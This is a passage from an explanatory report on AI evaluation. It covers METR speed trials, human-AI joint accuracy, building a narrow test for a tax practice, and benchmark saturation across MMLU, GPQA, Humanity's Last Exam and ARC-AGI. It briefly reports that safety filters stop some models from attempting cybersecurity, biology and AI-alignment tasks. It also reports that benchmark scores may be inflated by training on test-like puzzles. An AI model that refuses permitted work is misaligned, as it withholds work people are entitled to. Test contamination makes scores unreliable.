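| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning developers, second trial | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers, second trial | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The estimates now point towards a speed-up, but both confidence intervals include zero. The larger problem is that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made this worse.

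Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI, and AI halves the time for four of them but makes no difference to the rest. AI would cut the total from 100 hours to 80. If the developer keeps those four tasks out of the trial, the trial will find no effect. For this reason, METR thinks that its estimates are probably too low and that AI was speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier. It considers its data only very weak evidence of how much.

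Some developers also ran several agents at once and worked on something else while they waited, so they couldn't say how long any one task had taken. Much of the benefit may now come from working this way, which a trial that times tasks one by one can't easily measure. In METR's November pilot, Fable 5 users worked 1.8 times as fast as Opus 4.6 users. The pilot avoided the problem of withheld tasks by giving everyone the same task. But both groups had AI, so it doesn't show how much faster either was than people working without it.

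Another way to measure AI's effect is to count output. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, starts from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Using standard economic models, Kwa estimates that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output, though some METR colleagues disagree. The estimate assumes that each line of code is worth as much as before. METR's first trial gives reason to doubt this, because developers with AI wrote 47% more lines for tasks of the same expected length but took longer to finish them.

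Managers also can't rely on asking people whether AI helps. Raman and colleagues describe a study of health workers who test patients for conditions such as malaria. AI advice led the workers to reconsider their tests and diagnoses, and they preferred the notes they wrote with its help, but they got no better at giving tests to the patients who needed them.

### When people and AI do better together

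A score can also understate what people achieve with a system, because they can correct its mistakes. In one conversation from the Oxford study, Llama 3 misread the symptoms of a kidney stone, and the user helped it return to the right answer. METR found early signs that agents working alone could often write the core of a change to a software project but left out tests and documentation. A developer could finish that work even though an automatic grader might fail it.

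*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) measured such a gain directly. People managed stock with advice from a conventional algorithm, both with and without a language model's advice. The model also did the task alone, with advice from the algorithm. With the model's advice, people scored 0.534 on average, about 10% above the 0.484 achieved by the better of the other two arrangements. The experiment used only three sets of demand figures, but the gain on those was too large to attribute to chance.

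Whether the user adds anything depends on how often they fix errors and how often they spoil good answers. Let a be the chance that the system is right, k the chance that the user ends up right when it is, and r the chance that the user ends up right when it isn't. Then:

joint accuracy = a × k + (1 − a) × r

A system that is right only 30% of the time on a benchmark can still be useful. If its user keeps every right answer and fixes half of the wrong ones, the two together will be right 65% of the time. With a system that is right 95% of the time, the user has little left to fix. Even a user who fixed every error would make the results worse by replacing more than one right answer in 19 with a wrong one.

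The dermatology study shows both effects. Its counts imply that CORA was right in 87.5% of the 736 decisions. With its help, the doctors were right in 89.6% of the cases where CORA was right and 33.7% of those where it was wrong, or 82.6% overall. CORA made the doctors more accurate, but CORA alone would have been more accurate than they were with its help. If they had always known whether to trust CORA or themselves, they would have reached 94%.

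A 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, summarised in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), found the same pattern. People with AI generally did better than people without it. They beat the AI alone mostly on tasks where people working alone were better than the AI, and did worse than the AI alone where it was better. Most of the AI systems tested are old, but the reasoning still applies as models improve, because each gain in accuracy leaves less for a person to correct.

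People still get some things right that a better system gets wrong. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) compared people and AI on 3,957 items from safety-related tasks. AI alone was right on 65.3% of them, and groups of people were right on another 12.7%, so choosing the right answer whenever either had it would have scored 78%. The researchers tried giving people the AI's help and sending some items to people instead of the AI, but neither method consistently produced that gain. People with the AI's help corrected fewer of its errors than people who worked without it.

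## How should a test be fitted to a narrow use?

A firm that wants to know whether AI can help with one job can test it on that job directly. Suppose a US tax practice gets a lot of emails from clients who are about to sell their homes, and it wants an AI system to draft each reply for an accountant to check, edit and send.

Published scores don't show whether this would work. The best model scored about 80% on *TaxEval*, a set of tax questions from the model-testing company Vals AI, which has stopped running the test because scores have saturated. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026) introduces DAYJOB: Tax, a set of 50 assignments built around messy client records. The best model passed only 10.8% of attempts on it. Both test tax work, but neither consists of letters about home sales.

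Under the draft guidance announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, evaluators define their own objectives before choosing a benchmark. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) goes further and gives organisations a four-stage method for building their own assessments. In *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist* (2026), the risk consultant Marks welcomes the framework's lack of a standard list of tests. Marks has seen organisations become very good at showing that they completed an assessment without showing that they assessed the right risk.

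For the tax practice, a method along these lines could have nine steps:

1. State the decision and the claim it depends on.
2. Describe the users, inputs, tools and cost of each kind of error.
3. List the tasks and how often each one comes up.
4. Sample real cases, then add rare and costly ones.
5. Have practitioners write the rubric and set the pass mark before anyone sees results.
6. Measure how well people do on the same cases.
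7. Run each case several times.
8. Keep the cases private.
9. Compare the scores with what happens later.

### The decision and the cost of a mistake

The practice has to decide whether to give its accountants AI drafts of these replies for the next six months. That decision depends on a claim such as "With AI drafts, our accountants will send replies at least as accurate as today's, in less time." The practice can check this criterion claim directly, without having to show that the system understands tax law. The claim covers the accountants as well as the system, because they may correct a flawed draft or lose time rewriting a good one.

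*Design and Report Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026) lists four features of the setting that a test should specify: the materials, the tools, the system's role and the stage of the work. Here the materials are the client's email and file, including outdated documents and papers about other matters. If the test supplied only the two documents that matter, a good score would be little evidence that the system could find them. The system can search the file and do calculations, but it can't contact the client. It may suggest a closing date to the accountant but may not promise a tax result. Since the accountant will check the draft, the system also has to show where each date came from.

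An awkward sentence in one of these letters takes a minute to fix, but a mistake about the tax break for home sales could cost a client $37,500. The break lets a single homeowner exclude up to $250,000 of gain from taxable income, and this figure assumes a 15% tax rate. If each AI draft saves $60 of an accountant's time, one uncaught mistake of that size in every 625 letters would cancel out the savings.

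### Which cases go into the test

The practice can find out what clients ask by sorting its old emails. Suppose it has 1,000 from the past three years. In 900 the client's history is simple, and in the other 100 something complicates it, such as a divorce, an inherited share or a period when the client rented the home out. DAPLab's *TaxLab*, which introduces a tax-filing benchmark from a Columbia University research group, notes that it is hard to determine what range of tax situations a benchmark covers, but a practice can count the situations in its own emails.

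Staff shouldn't choose the test cases from memory, because they will remember the difficult ones. If they are twice as likely to pick an unusual email as a routine one, unusual emails will make up 18% of the test instead of 10%. The practice could correct for this if it knew how likely staff were to remember each email, but nobody knows that. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) therefore argues for a probability sample, in which every case has a known chance of selection.

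Some evaluators try to save money by using an algorithm to pick a small, informative set of cases. In a study the same paper cites, none of these methods consistently beat a random subset when the model being tested was more accurate than the models used to develop the methods, as new models usually are.

A purely random sample would also contain too few unusual emails, only about 12 of 120. If the system handled seven of those correctly, its true success rate on unusual emails could be anywhere from 32% to 81% (this and later ranges are at 95% confidence). The practice would do better to draw 60 emails at random from each group. If the system then got 36 of the 60 unusual ones right, the range would narrow to between 47% and 71%.

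Suppose it gets 57 of the 60 routine emails right, or 95%, and 36 of the 60 unusual ones, or 60%. The plain average is 77.5%, but half the test cases are unusual, compared with a tenth of the practice's real emails. To estimate how the system will do on the real mix, the practice multiplies each group's score by that group's share of the work:

expected score = share of routine cases × score on them + share of unusual cases × score on them

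0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 60% = 91.5%

A firm that specialises in divorce might get as many unusual emails as routine ones, so 77.5% would be the right estimate for that firm. The same system would get 22.5% of that firm's drafts wrong and 8.5% of the other firm's.

*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) recommends the same kind of reweighting for published benchmarks and gives a theoretical reason to expect equal weights to overstate a system's accuracy. In its model, a system is least reliable in the widest gaps in its knowledge, and users are more likely to encounter wide gaps than narrow ones. Under its basic assumptions, a benchmark that counts every gap equally shows only half the average squared error that users experience. Real benchmarks can also understate accuracy, as the practice's unweighted average did.

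The accountants should add a few cases that would be disastrous to get wrong but haven't come up in three years. Nobody knows how often these will occur, so they should be scored separately.

### What the client didn't ask

One DAYJOB: Tax case closely matches the tax practice's work. Anna moved out of her condo in August 2024 and wants to know whether closing the sale in October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for tax. To exclude the gain, a seller must normally have lived in the home for at least two of the five years before the sale. An AI agent correctly concluded that either date would meet this requirement.

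But Anna will stop meeting it around the end of August 2027, because if she sells after that, she will have lived there for less than two of the previous five years. If her buyer pulled out and she didn't sell until that autumn, she could lose the exclusion. Surge AI reports that Opus identified this deadline in all five attempts and Astra in none.

A letter could have received full marks on a rubric that covered only Anna's question and still left her at risk of a large tax bill. So before anyone sees an AI draft, two accountants should work through each case separately and write down what a good adviser would raise without being asked. They could consider what might change before the sale and which missing facts would affect the answer. In Anna's case, those facts include whether she rented out the condo after she moved and whether she has recently used the exclusion on another home.

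The scoring rule determines how much such an omission matters. In DAYJOB: Tax, an attempt passes if it meets at least 95% of the criteria. If a rubric had 20 equally weighted criteria, a letter that got everything right except the deadline would score 95% and pass. Vals AI's tax research benchmark guards against this. Tax experts write an average of 23.6 checks per question, weight each one from 1 to 3, and mark roughly 40% as must-pass, which means that a correct answer can't omit them.

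Hua and colleagues suggest working out the rubric from what the next person needs in order to use the work. They also want it to cover whether the system used the right materials and stayed within its role. For Anna's letter, the must-pass checks might be:

- The draft correctly states whether each proposed date qualifies.
- It gives the last date on which a sale would qualify and explains what Anna could lose after that.
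- It shows the accountant which document the moving date came from.
- It lists any missing fact that could change the answer, instead of assuming one.

A system that spots deadlines can still make unsupported assumptions. In another DAYJOB: Tax case, Opus 5.5 told a separating couple, without checking, that they weren't legally married, and based its advice about their retirement accounts on that assumption.

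If the rubric rewards only warnings, letters that list every conceivable risk may score highest. The practice also needs a check against excessive warnings, such as requiring the deadline to come before any minor caveats.

The partners should set the pass mark before the first run. If they already know that their favourite system scored 88%, a pass mark of 85% will look reasonable. They might require a weighted score of at least 90% and set a separate limit on serious errors. With 120 cases, the estimate of 91.5% is uncertain by about five points in either direction, so it wouldn't be firm evidence that the system had met the 90% requirement.

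### How many cases can rule out a serious error?

Ruling out a rare, serious error takes far more cases than estimating an average. Suppose a system makes no serious errors in 300 randomly chosen emails. If its true rate of serious errors were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)^300, which is 5% when p is about 1%. The practice can therefore be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 1%. When a test finds no serious errors, this limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases.

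If the system makes five serious errors in 300 cases, the best estimate is 1.7%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7% to 3.8%. That range is a Wilson interval, where q is the observed rate, n is the number of cases and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence:

(q + z²/2n ± z × √(q(1 − q)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

An accountant checks every draft. Without that check, a 1% rate of serious errors would be far too high, because at $37,500 per mistake, errors would cost an average of $375 per letter, while each letter saves $60. The practice would break even at one error in 625 letters, and ruling out a higher rate would take about 1,900 cases without a serious error. If the accountant catches four in five serious errors, the practice can accept five times as many in the drafts, or one in 125, and 375 clean cases are enough.

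The practice should measure what share of faults the accountant catches. It can do this by mixing drafts that have known faults with the ordinary ones, before anything goes to a client. Some of those faults should be omissions, which are probably harder to catch than false statements because there is nothing on the page to correct.

Running 60 emails five times each gives less information about a system's error rate than running 300 different emails once. A system tends to repeat its errors on the same cases, so handling all 60 emails without an error may only rule out error rates above about 5%, however many times the practice runs them. Repeat runs show whether the system handles the same email consistently. Rivet's *TaxBench*, a benchmark that a tax company built from real client questions, reports both pass@1 (success on a single attempt) and pass^5 (success on all five attempts) for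 this reason. Opus's five successes with Anna's deadline are encouraging, but a system that identified the deadline only 55% of the time would still have a 5% chance of identifying it in all five attempts.

Chance can also determine which system looks best. On DAYJOB: Tax, Claude Sonnet 5.5 came first with 10.8%, followed by Fable 5.1 with 9.6% and Opus 5.5 with 9.2%. If Surge AI ran all 50 assignments five times, as it did with Anna's, these scores represent 27, 24 and 23 passes in 250 attempts. Those gaps are too small to guide a firm's choice between the three models.

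### Testing the accountants and protecting the cases

The practice also needs to know how good its accountants' first drafts are. If senior staff corrected the archived replies before sending them, those replies will make the first drafts look better than they were. Two accountants could write new drafts for 40 of the test emails, with their usual references and in their usual time. A third could then grade these alongside the AI drafts without knowing which were which. If the accountants miss an important deadline in 15% of cases, a system that misses it in 10% would be an improvement, even though 10% sounds alarming.

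The practice is making a claim about finished letters, so it should test those too. It could randomly choose which emails in a new batch the accountants answer with an AI draft and which they answer from a blank page, then compare the accuracy of the finished letters and the time they took.

Whoever adjusts the system's instructions should work with a separate set of emails and never see the final test cases. Publishing those cases could also put them in a future model's training data. Surge AI, for instance, has posted a DAYJOB: Tax dataset on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment* (Bordoloi, 2026) describes a programme that avoids this risk by testing models on hidden datasets, starting with image analysis.

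To protect its clients and its test, a tax practice should remove names and account numbers from the emails while keeping the intervals between dates, and use a provider that agrees not to train on its data.

### What happens after the letters go out

A test score is a prediction about later work, so the practice should check whether it comes true. Each month, a senior accountant could review 20 randomly chosen letters against the same rubric. The practice could also record how much editing each draft needed and whether the types of case that scored badly in the test are the ones that cause trouble in real work.

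Client feedback is a poor substitute for this review. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) cites a deployed system whose answers appeared to be good 34% of the time in raw feedback, but 83% of the time after correction. If selective feedback explains the whole gap, people who got bad answers must have been more than nine times as likely to respond as people who got good ones. The paper's correction starts by sorting conversations into similar groups, estimating quality in each, and weighting the groups by their true size, as the practice did with its routine and unusual emails.

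In tax advice, the bias could easily be in the opposite direction. A client whose letter omits a deadline will probably thank the accountant, and will discover the omission only if the sale is delayed.

*Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar check for medicine. Researchers would match the invented patients in an exam-based benchmark with similar real patients in hospital records, then test whether models that do well on the invented patients also do well on the real ones. They would also use the records to find common conditions that the benchmark leaves out. This matters because 60% of the studies in the 100 most cited papers on medical language models used exam-based benchmarks.

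The practice will have to design much of this follow-up itself. In a NIST report, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) write that best practices and validated methods for monitoring AI systems after deployment are only beginning to emerge.

### Choosing what to test without an archive

A new firm has no old emails to sample, so it needs another way to decide what to test. It could look for an existing benchmark that resembles the job. Raman and colleagues propose that benchmark makers publish BenchmarkCards, which state the assumptions built into a test. A firm would then go through the card and mark which assumptions hold in its own setting. Filled in from Surge AI's description, a card for DAYJOB: Tax might look like this:

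| Question | DAYJOB: Tax | The tax practice |
|---|---|---|
| What is the intended use? | Professional assignments in eight areas of tax | First drafts of replies about home sales |
| Who wrote the cases? | Tax experts | Clients |
| Do the cases contain all the facts? | Not always, and records may conflict | Not always, but staff can phone the client |
| Is there one request or a conversation? | One request with a set of records | Often several emails |
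| Is the system's output final? | Yes | No, an accountant edits it |
| What outcome counts? | Meeting 95% of the rubric | Correct advice in time to act on it |

Raman and colleagues use the term "task assumptions" for the assumptions about who writes the cases, how complete the cases are and how the exchange unfolds. Benchmark makers can improve on these, for instance by using real clients' emails. The last two rows contain "outcome assumptions", which depend on what people do with the output, so testing them requires an experiment with accountants. Raman and colleagues recommend testing the task assumptions first and then running experiments on the most important outcome assumptions.

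The cards take little work to make, and they could stop a firm from relying on an unsuitable benchmark. But as Raman and colleagues acknowledge, nobody has yet validated them. Benchmark makers can also list only the assumptions they have noticed.

Test makers can also start from an official list of what people in an occupation do. Patwardhan and colleagues built GDPval to cover most of the work activities that the US government records for the 44 occupations in the test. Such lists help test makers avoid testing only what is easy to test, but the entries are often too broad to turn into a test. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) quotes one entry for computer scientists that would cover almost everything an AI engineer does.

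Epoch AI wrote its own list of more than 60 tasks in AI research. It split any task whose parts AI might plausibly automate at very different times. The same rule would help a tax firm. Advising someone on a home sale includes counting the months between two dates and noticing that a client hasn't mentioned a recent divorce. A system may be good at counting the months long before it is good at noticing the omission.

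Hua and colleagues sorted 12,464 official task statements into 18 activities that recur across occupations, such as inspection, record-keeping and advising. Writing the home-sale letters is mainly advising, which the researchers define as tailoring a recommendation to a specific person or case. A test of general tax questions would not measure that tailoring. But a list of activities can't show how often each one comes up in a particular office or how serious a mistake would be there.

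GDPx instead covers the 11 fields where its makers expect advanced AI to be most valuable. Kan and colleagues created its 206 tasks with 14 specialist data companies. By late November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra led with 19.3%, followed by Fable 5.2 with 16.4%. These low scores leave plenty of room to measure progress, but they are of little use to the tax practice because the fields include neither tax nor real estate.

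GDPx also shows that the right ranking can depend on the user. Safety filters sometimes block models from attempting tasks in cybersecurity, biology and AI alignment, which lowers the overall scores of Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Kan and colleagues publish a second ranking that leaves out those three fields and gives partial credit in law and finance. A biology laboratory should count blocked tasks as failures because it would not get that work done, but a law firm has little reason to care about them.

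### Is a narrow test worth the trouble?

Grading will probably take the most work. At 15 minutes per letter, 300 letters take 75 hours, and someone has to write the rubrics first. Raman and colleagues respond to this concern by arguing that a few real samples are enough to test a benchmark's task assumptions, and that simpler tests are enough once those assumptions hold. This is reasonable for finding large differences, since 20 real emails could easily show that clients leave out their moving dates. But 20 letters without a serious error would rule out only error rates above about 14%.

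A small firm can reduce the cost by testing several systems on 30 emails, then grading more letters only for the best system. It can also restrict how it uses the system. If an accountant has to work out the residence dates separately for every letter, the firm no longer needs hundreds of cases to show that the system rarely gets those dates wrong.

Narrow tests are also easy to overfit. If staff keep adjusting the instructions until the score rises, they will eventually fit the system to the quirks of the 120 test emails. Marks highlights NIST's warning about Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure can stop being a good one when it becomes a target. Because new clients write to the practice every week, it can compare scores on old and new emails of the same types. A fall from 95% on the old emails to 80% on the new ones would suggest that much of the improvement was specific to the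 old ones. The practice will still have to replace the whole test eventually, as tax law, its clients and the systems change.

The objection that a narrow test doesn't measure performance on other uses is correct. Success with home-sale letters is very weak evidence that a system can handle payroll tax, so the practice would need to test it on new cases before using it for payroll work. But a firm with 50 small uses for AI can't reasonably build 50 tests of 300 cases each.

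For many of those uses, a general index is enough. An office that wants help rewording emails and summarising meetings can pick a model near the top of an index and switch if staff dislike it. Mistakes in this work do little harm and are easy to notice, and the uses are too varied to list. The index from Artificial Analysis, which combines nine evaluations, is designed for such general comparisons. It mainly tests text in English, so it would be a weaker guide for an office that works in Spanish.

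The tax practice could use an index to choose five candidates, try them on 30 emails, and run the full test on the best one or two. The practice shouldn't rely on the index alone because, although it can switch models in an afternoon, a client who has sold a home after the deadline can't undo the sale.

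## Why must tests be re-examined as AI improves?

The tax practice will have to keep replacing its test, partly because AI systems change. If a system fails in March, its successor may pass in September, but by then the March cases may no longer cover the mistakes that matter. Published benchmarks become outdated in the same way, often within months.

Benchmarks become less informative as AI improves because of how people build them. Someone notices a task that current systems can't do, thinks it calls for an important ability, and writes a few hundred examples. The benchmark then measures one specific limit. When a later system passes, that limit is gone, but the pass is weak evidence about other limits because nobody chose the items to expose them. Evaluators who want to know what the system still can't do have to find the next limit and build a test around it.

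On Epoch AI's podcast, Anson Ho asked two colleagues whether benchmarks are doomed. Greg Burnham, who leads the benchmarking team, doesn't think saturation is a problem in itself. Even a benchmark that systems pass on the day of its release replaces a vague impression of progress with a number. He thinks a high score on GPQA means that a system can answer self-contained graduate-level science questions, but that the benchmark could never show how much this helps a working scientist.

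Burnham's example is the Winograd schema, a sentence with an ambiguous pronoun that takes some knowledge of the world to resolve. (In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", "it" is the trophy.) One list of signs that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived included a near-perfect score on these sentences. AI systems later reached that score, and the world didn't change overnight. Burnham still thinks the result mattered, because clumsiness with language had been one big obstacle to useful AI and was now mostly gone.

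Tom Adamczewski, who builds benchmarks at Epoch AI, is less comfortable. In 2020, Adamczewski would have expected AI that could answer half of the GPQA questions correctly to have much larger economic effects than it did. Adamczewski suspects that long, messy work is inherently hard to capture in a benchmark. This worry is harder to answer than Ho's, because interpreting each passed test carefully doesn't help much if every new test leaves out that kind of work.

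### From MMLU to Humanity's Last Exam

MMLU, released in 2020, tests knowledge with multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from school mathematics to law. GPT-3 scored about 44%, where guessing would score 25%. By early 2025 the best models scored above 90%.

GPQA followed in late 2023, with questions meant to be too hard for a clever person to answer with a search engine. It tested them on experts from other fields who had full web access. GPT-4 scored about 39%. The benchmark lasted roughly two years, through the arrival of models that reason before answering, and Burnham credits the effort spent having experts check one another's questions. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.0% on the Diamond set.

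Akhtar and colleagues offer a way to decide when a test like this has stopped separating the best models. They compare the gap between the first and fifth scores, s₁ and s₅, with the gap that chance could produce:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / √(s₁(1 − s₁)/m + s₅(1 − s₅)/m)

saturation index = e^(−R²)

An index near 1 means the top models are indistinguishable. Akhtar and colleagues set m to the square root of the number of questions, so that very large benchmarks don't dominate. In OpenAI's table, the top five scores on GPQA Diamond run from 96.0% to 93.7%, a gap of four or five questions. With 198 questions, m is about 14 and the index is 0.93, which Akhtar and colleagues would class as very high saturation. If m were 198, the index would be 0.34, which is only moderate. The label therefore depends heavily on a judgement about how to set m, although the gap is within the noise either way.

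Humanity's Last Exam was the next, harder test, with 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 experts. The University of Sydney reports that the top score rose from 8% in early 2025 to 38.3% a year later, and by September 2026 Claude Fable 5.1 had scored 65.0%. Claude was allowed to use tools for that last score, which may explain some of the rise.

Akhtar and colleagues found that keeping a benchmark's questions private doesn't seem to prevent saturation, but only four of their 60 benchmarks were private, too few to be sure. Benchmarks with larger test sets were less saturated. Older benchmarks were somewhat more saturated, though the trend on its own was not statistically significant.

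### Three versions of ARC-AGI

ARC-AGI instead uses puzzles that need almost no knowledge. In the first version, which François Chollet introduced in 2019, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Chollet wanted to measure how efficiently a system learns a new skill, and every puzzle has its own rule so that memorised answers are useless.

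Chollet's ARC-AGI benchmark remained hard for AI systems for about five years. According to his account, reproduced in Willison (2024), scores took four years to rise from 0% with GPT-3 to 5% with GPT-4o. OpenAI's o3 then scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. Chollet wrote that all intuition about AI capabilities would need updating.

ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025. It uses the same format as the original test, but its rules take several steps to apply. A typical puzzle takes a person about five minutes, compared with 30 seconds for the original. At first, o3 scored about 3% on the new test.

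The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the third version, which replaces the puzzles with small games. Nobody tells the player the rules or even the goal. The player has to explore, work out what winning means, and do so without wasting moves. The score for each level depends on how many actions a person needed:

level score = min(1.15, human actions / AI actions)²

In ARC-AGI-3, an AI that needs ten times as many actions as a person to finish a level scores 1% for that level, and later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, finishing only the first in as many actions as a person earns 6.7%. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported the launch results: "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%." The paper lists 0.50% for the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, so models were barely getting through the opening levels.

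| Benchmark | Built to test | Early score | Recent score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (2020) | Knowledge in 57 subjects | 44% (GPT-3) | Above 90% by early 2025 |
| GPQA (2023) | Expert science that a search can't answer | 39% (GPT-4) | 96.0% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Humanity's Last Exam (2025) | Questions at the edge of academic knowledge | 8% (o1) | 65.0% with tools (Claude Fable 5.1) |
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Learning a new rule from a few examples | 0% (GPT-3) | 98.5% (GPT-6.2) |
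| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | Combining several new rules | 3% (o3) | 95.8% (GPT-6.2) |
| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | Learning an unexplained game by playing | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 100% (GPT-6.2) |

The recent ARC scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*. High scores on the first two versions may be partly due to training on ARC or similar puzzles. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning used ARC's own colour code, in which 3 is green and 6 is magenta, although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor ARC. Developers can also generate millions of ARC-style puzzles and train models on the solutions. ARC Prize therefore deliberately made the hidden games in ARC-AGI-3 unlike the public ones.

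GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 in September, just over five months after the test's release. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, in a run at its highest reasoning effort, the model used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions even after AI could finish the games, and it reports that it was wrong.

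ARC Prize calls the result a major milestone and meaningful progress towards generalisation, but it doesn't call Astra an AGI. It notes that it said when it launched the test that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI. The games have fixed mechanics and definite goals, so they don't represent the complexity of the real world. The next tests may look at open-ended innovation and AI that improves itself. Cost is another limit. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 a game if it covered the 55 games in that set. ARC Prize paid people about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed.

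A near-perfect benchmark score may not show that an AI system can work like a human expert. A month after the ARC result, Astra's work on every task fell short of the standard Epoch AI sets for its own employees.

### Why findings of failure expire

A failure is evidence about one model under one set of conditions. Astra scored 99.9% in a scaffold that preserves its hidden reasoning between moves, but at best 62.7% in ARC Prize's standard scaffold, which carries forward only the notes the model saves. At low reasoning effort, it scored 98.0% in the first scaffold and 17.5% in the standard one. An evaluator who had run only the low-effort test in the standard scaffold could have concluded that AI can't learn new games.

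How much a failure should count depends on the quality of the elicitation. Let a be the probability, before the test, that the system has the ability, and e the chance that the test brings it out if it's there. If a system without the ability never passes, then after a failure:

probability that it has the ability = a(1 − e) / (a(1 − e) + 1 − a)

Suppose there is a 50% chance that an AI system has an ability, and that a system without it would always fail the test. If the test would bring out the ability 95% of the time, a failure lowers that chance to about 5%. If a clumsy setup would bring it out only 60% of the time, a failure lowers the chance only to about 29%.

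More effort doesn't always help, though. Researchers designed a scaffold around a few of the public ARC-AGI-3 games. It raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% in one game but left it at 0% in another. The first failure was mostly due to poor elicitation, but the second may have been a real limit of the model.

A claim about learning from practice shows how quickly such findings can go out of date. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (1 July 2026) reported that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had each played *Earthborne Rangers*, an obscure and complicated card-based game, up to 30 times. The models could take notes between games, but they barely improved and stayed far below an experienced player, who had achieved 20 of the 21 objectives. A strategy guide added only 2 to 3.5 objectives. Epoch AI warned that it might have missed a simple way to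 get better results. In mid-August, another Epoch AI article still reported little or no learning.

Astra came out in early September. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* now reports that leading models do better on average than the median person tested and occasionally match the best. By October, models were also learning from practice. In one setting, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved five more objectives with ten games than with two, and other leading models gained two or three.

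Part of the change in results came from how the test was run and scored. When an agent's record of its work gets too long, software replaces the older part with a summary. Doing this sooner raised GPT-5.5's score by 13.3 percentage points, or nearly three objectives. Epoch AI had also started counting the better of the last two games instead of an average, which raises any player's score. The July finding may still be roughly right about the three models it covered, but its broader headline claim about "AI" held for about two months.

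Models have also improved at tasks involving furniture assembly. In May 2026, Epoch AI gave models an IKEA manual and photographs of the parts, and asked in which step each part first appeared. Top models scored around 40%. By October, Epoch AI reported that models had become much better at spotting mistakes in furniture assembly.

### When test makers keep only what models fail

Selecting questions because models fail them keeps a test useful for longer, but it also distorts the scores. Suppose models A and B each answer 80% of 1,000 candidate questions correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. The test maker keeps the 200 questions that A got wrong. A now scores about 0%, while B, which is no better, scores about 80%. Real models share many of their mistakes, so the effect is usually smaller. Even so, some of the early rise in scores on Humanity's Last Exam could have come from testing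 models that weren't used to choose the questions.

Keeping only the questions that the best models fail also raises the share of questions with wrong answers in the key. If 50 of 1,000 questions have wrong answers in the key, a good model will fail nearly all of them. If it can solve 80% of the 950 sound questions, it will fail another 190. A test made from its failures would then have about 240 questions, about 21% of them faulty. If the model could solve 95% of the sound questions, just over half of its failures would be faulty questions. Test makers who filter this way therefore need to check their answer keys more carefully with every generation of models.

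ARC's designers also select tasks based on human performance. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes the puzzles as hard for AI yet easy for humans. A game could enter ARC-AGI-3 only if at least two of the ten people who tried it finished every level. The 100% human score follows from this rule and doesn't mean that a typical person would finish every game. On ARC-AGI-2, people solved about three quarters of the puzzles they attempted.

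Tests still need hard questions, because only those separate strong models. But a low score on questions chosen because models failed them can't show how often a model fails in ordinary use. The same caution applies to Humanity's First Exam, where at least one model had failed each of the easy questions, and to Epoch AI's study of its own jobs, which dropped a chart task that models could already do.

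### Is a harder test just a moved goalpost?

This history can look like bad faith to people who expect a lot from AI. In their view, sceptics name something that machines can't do, then say it never mattered once a machine does it. Test makers reply that each test was only about one limit. Which side is right in each case depends on what people said before the result.

Anyone who would have counted a failure against AI has to count a pass in its favour. This follows from probability:

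belief now = chance of a pass × belief after a pass + chance of a failure × belief after a failure

Suppose a critic thinks there is a 30% chance that AI can learn unfamiliar games as well as people do. The critic also thinks there is a 10% chance that a system will pass a good test of this within a year, and would lower the 30% to 25% if none did. To be consistent, the critic must raise it to 75% if a system passes, because 0.1 × 75% + 0.9 × 25% = 30%. A critic who stays at 30% after a pass either never thought the test was good or is making an excuse.

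ARC Prize mostly handled this well. Its paper had defined beating ARC-AGI-3 as matching human efficiency on unseen games, and the team accepted that Astra had done so. It also relaxed a rule in AI's favour. The paper had said that official scores would not use a harness (its word for a scaffold), but ARC Prize now publishes results from the standard scaffold and from one that uses the developer's own features. However, ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* had earlier offered its data on human players as "the receipt" for the statement that AGI didn't yet exist. The data no longer supports that statement, although ARC Prize hasn't contradicted itself, because failing a test can show that a system isn't AGI even if passing doesn't show that it is. ARC Prize also describes the gap between AI and people as a moving target by definition. Its series of tests would be easier to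 trust if it also said what result would end the series.

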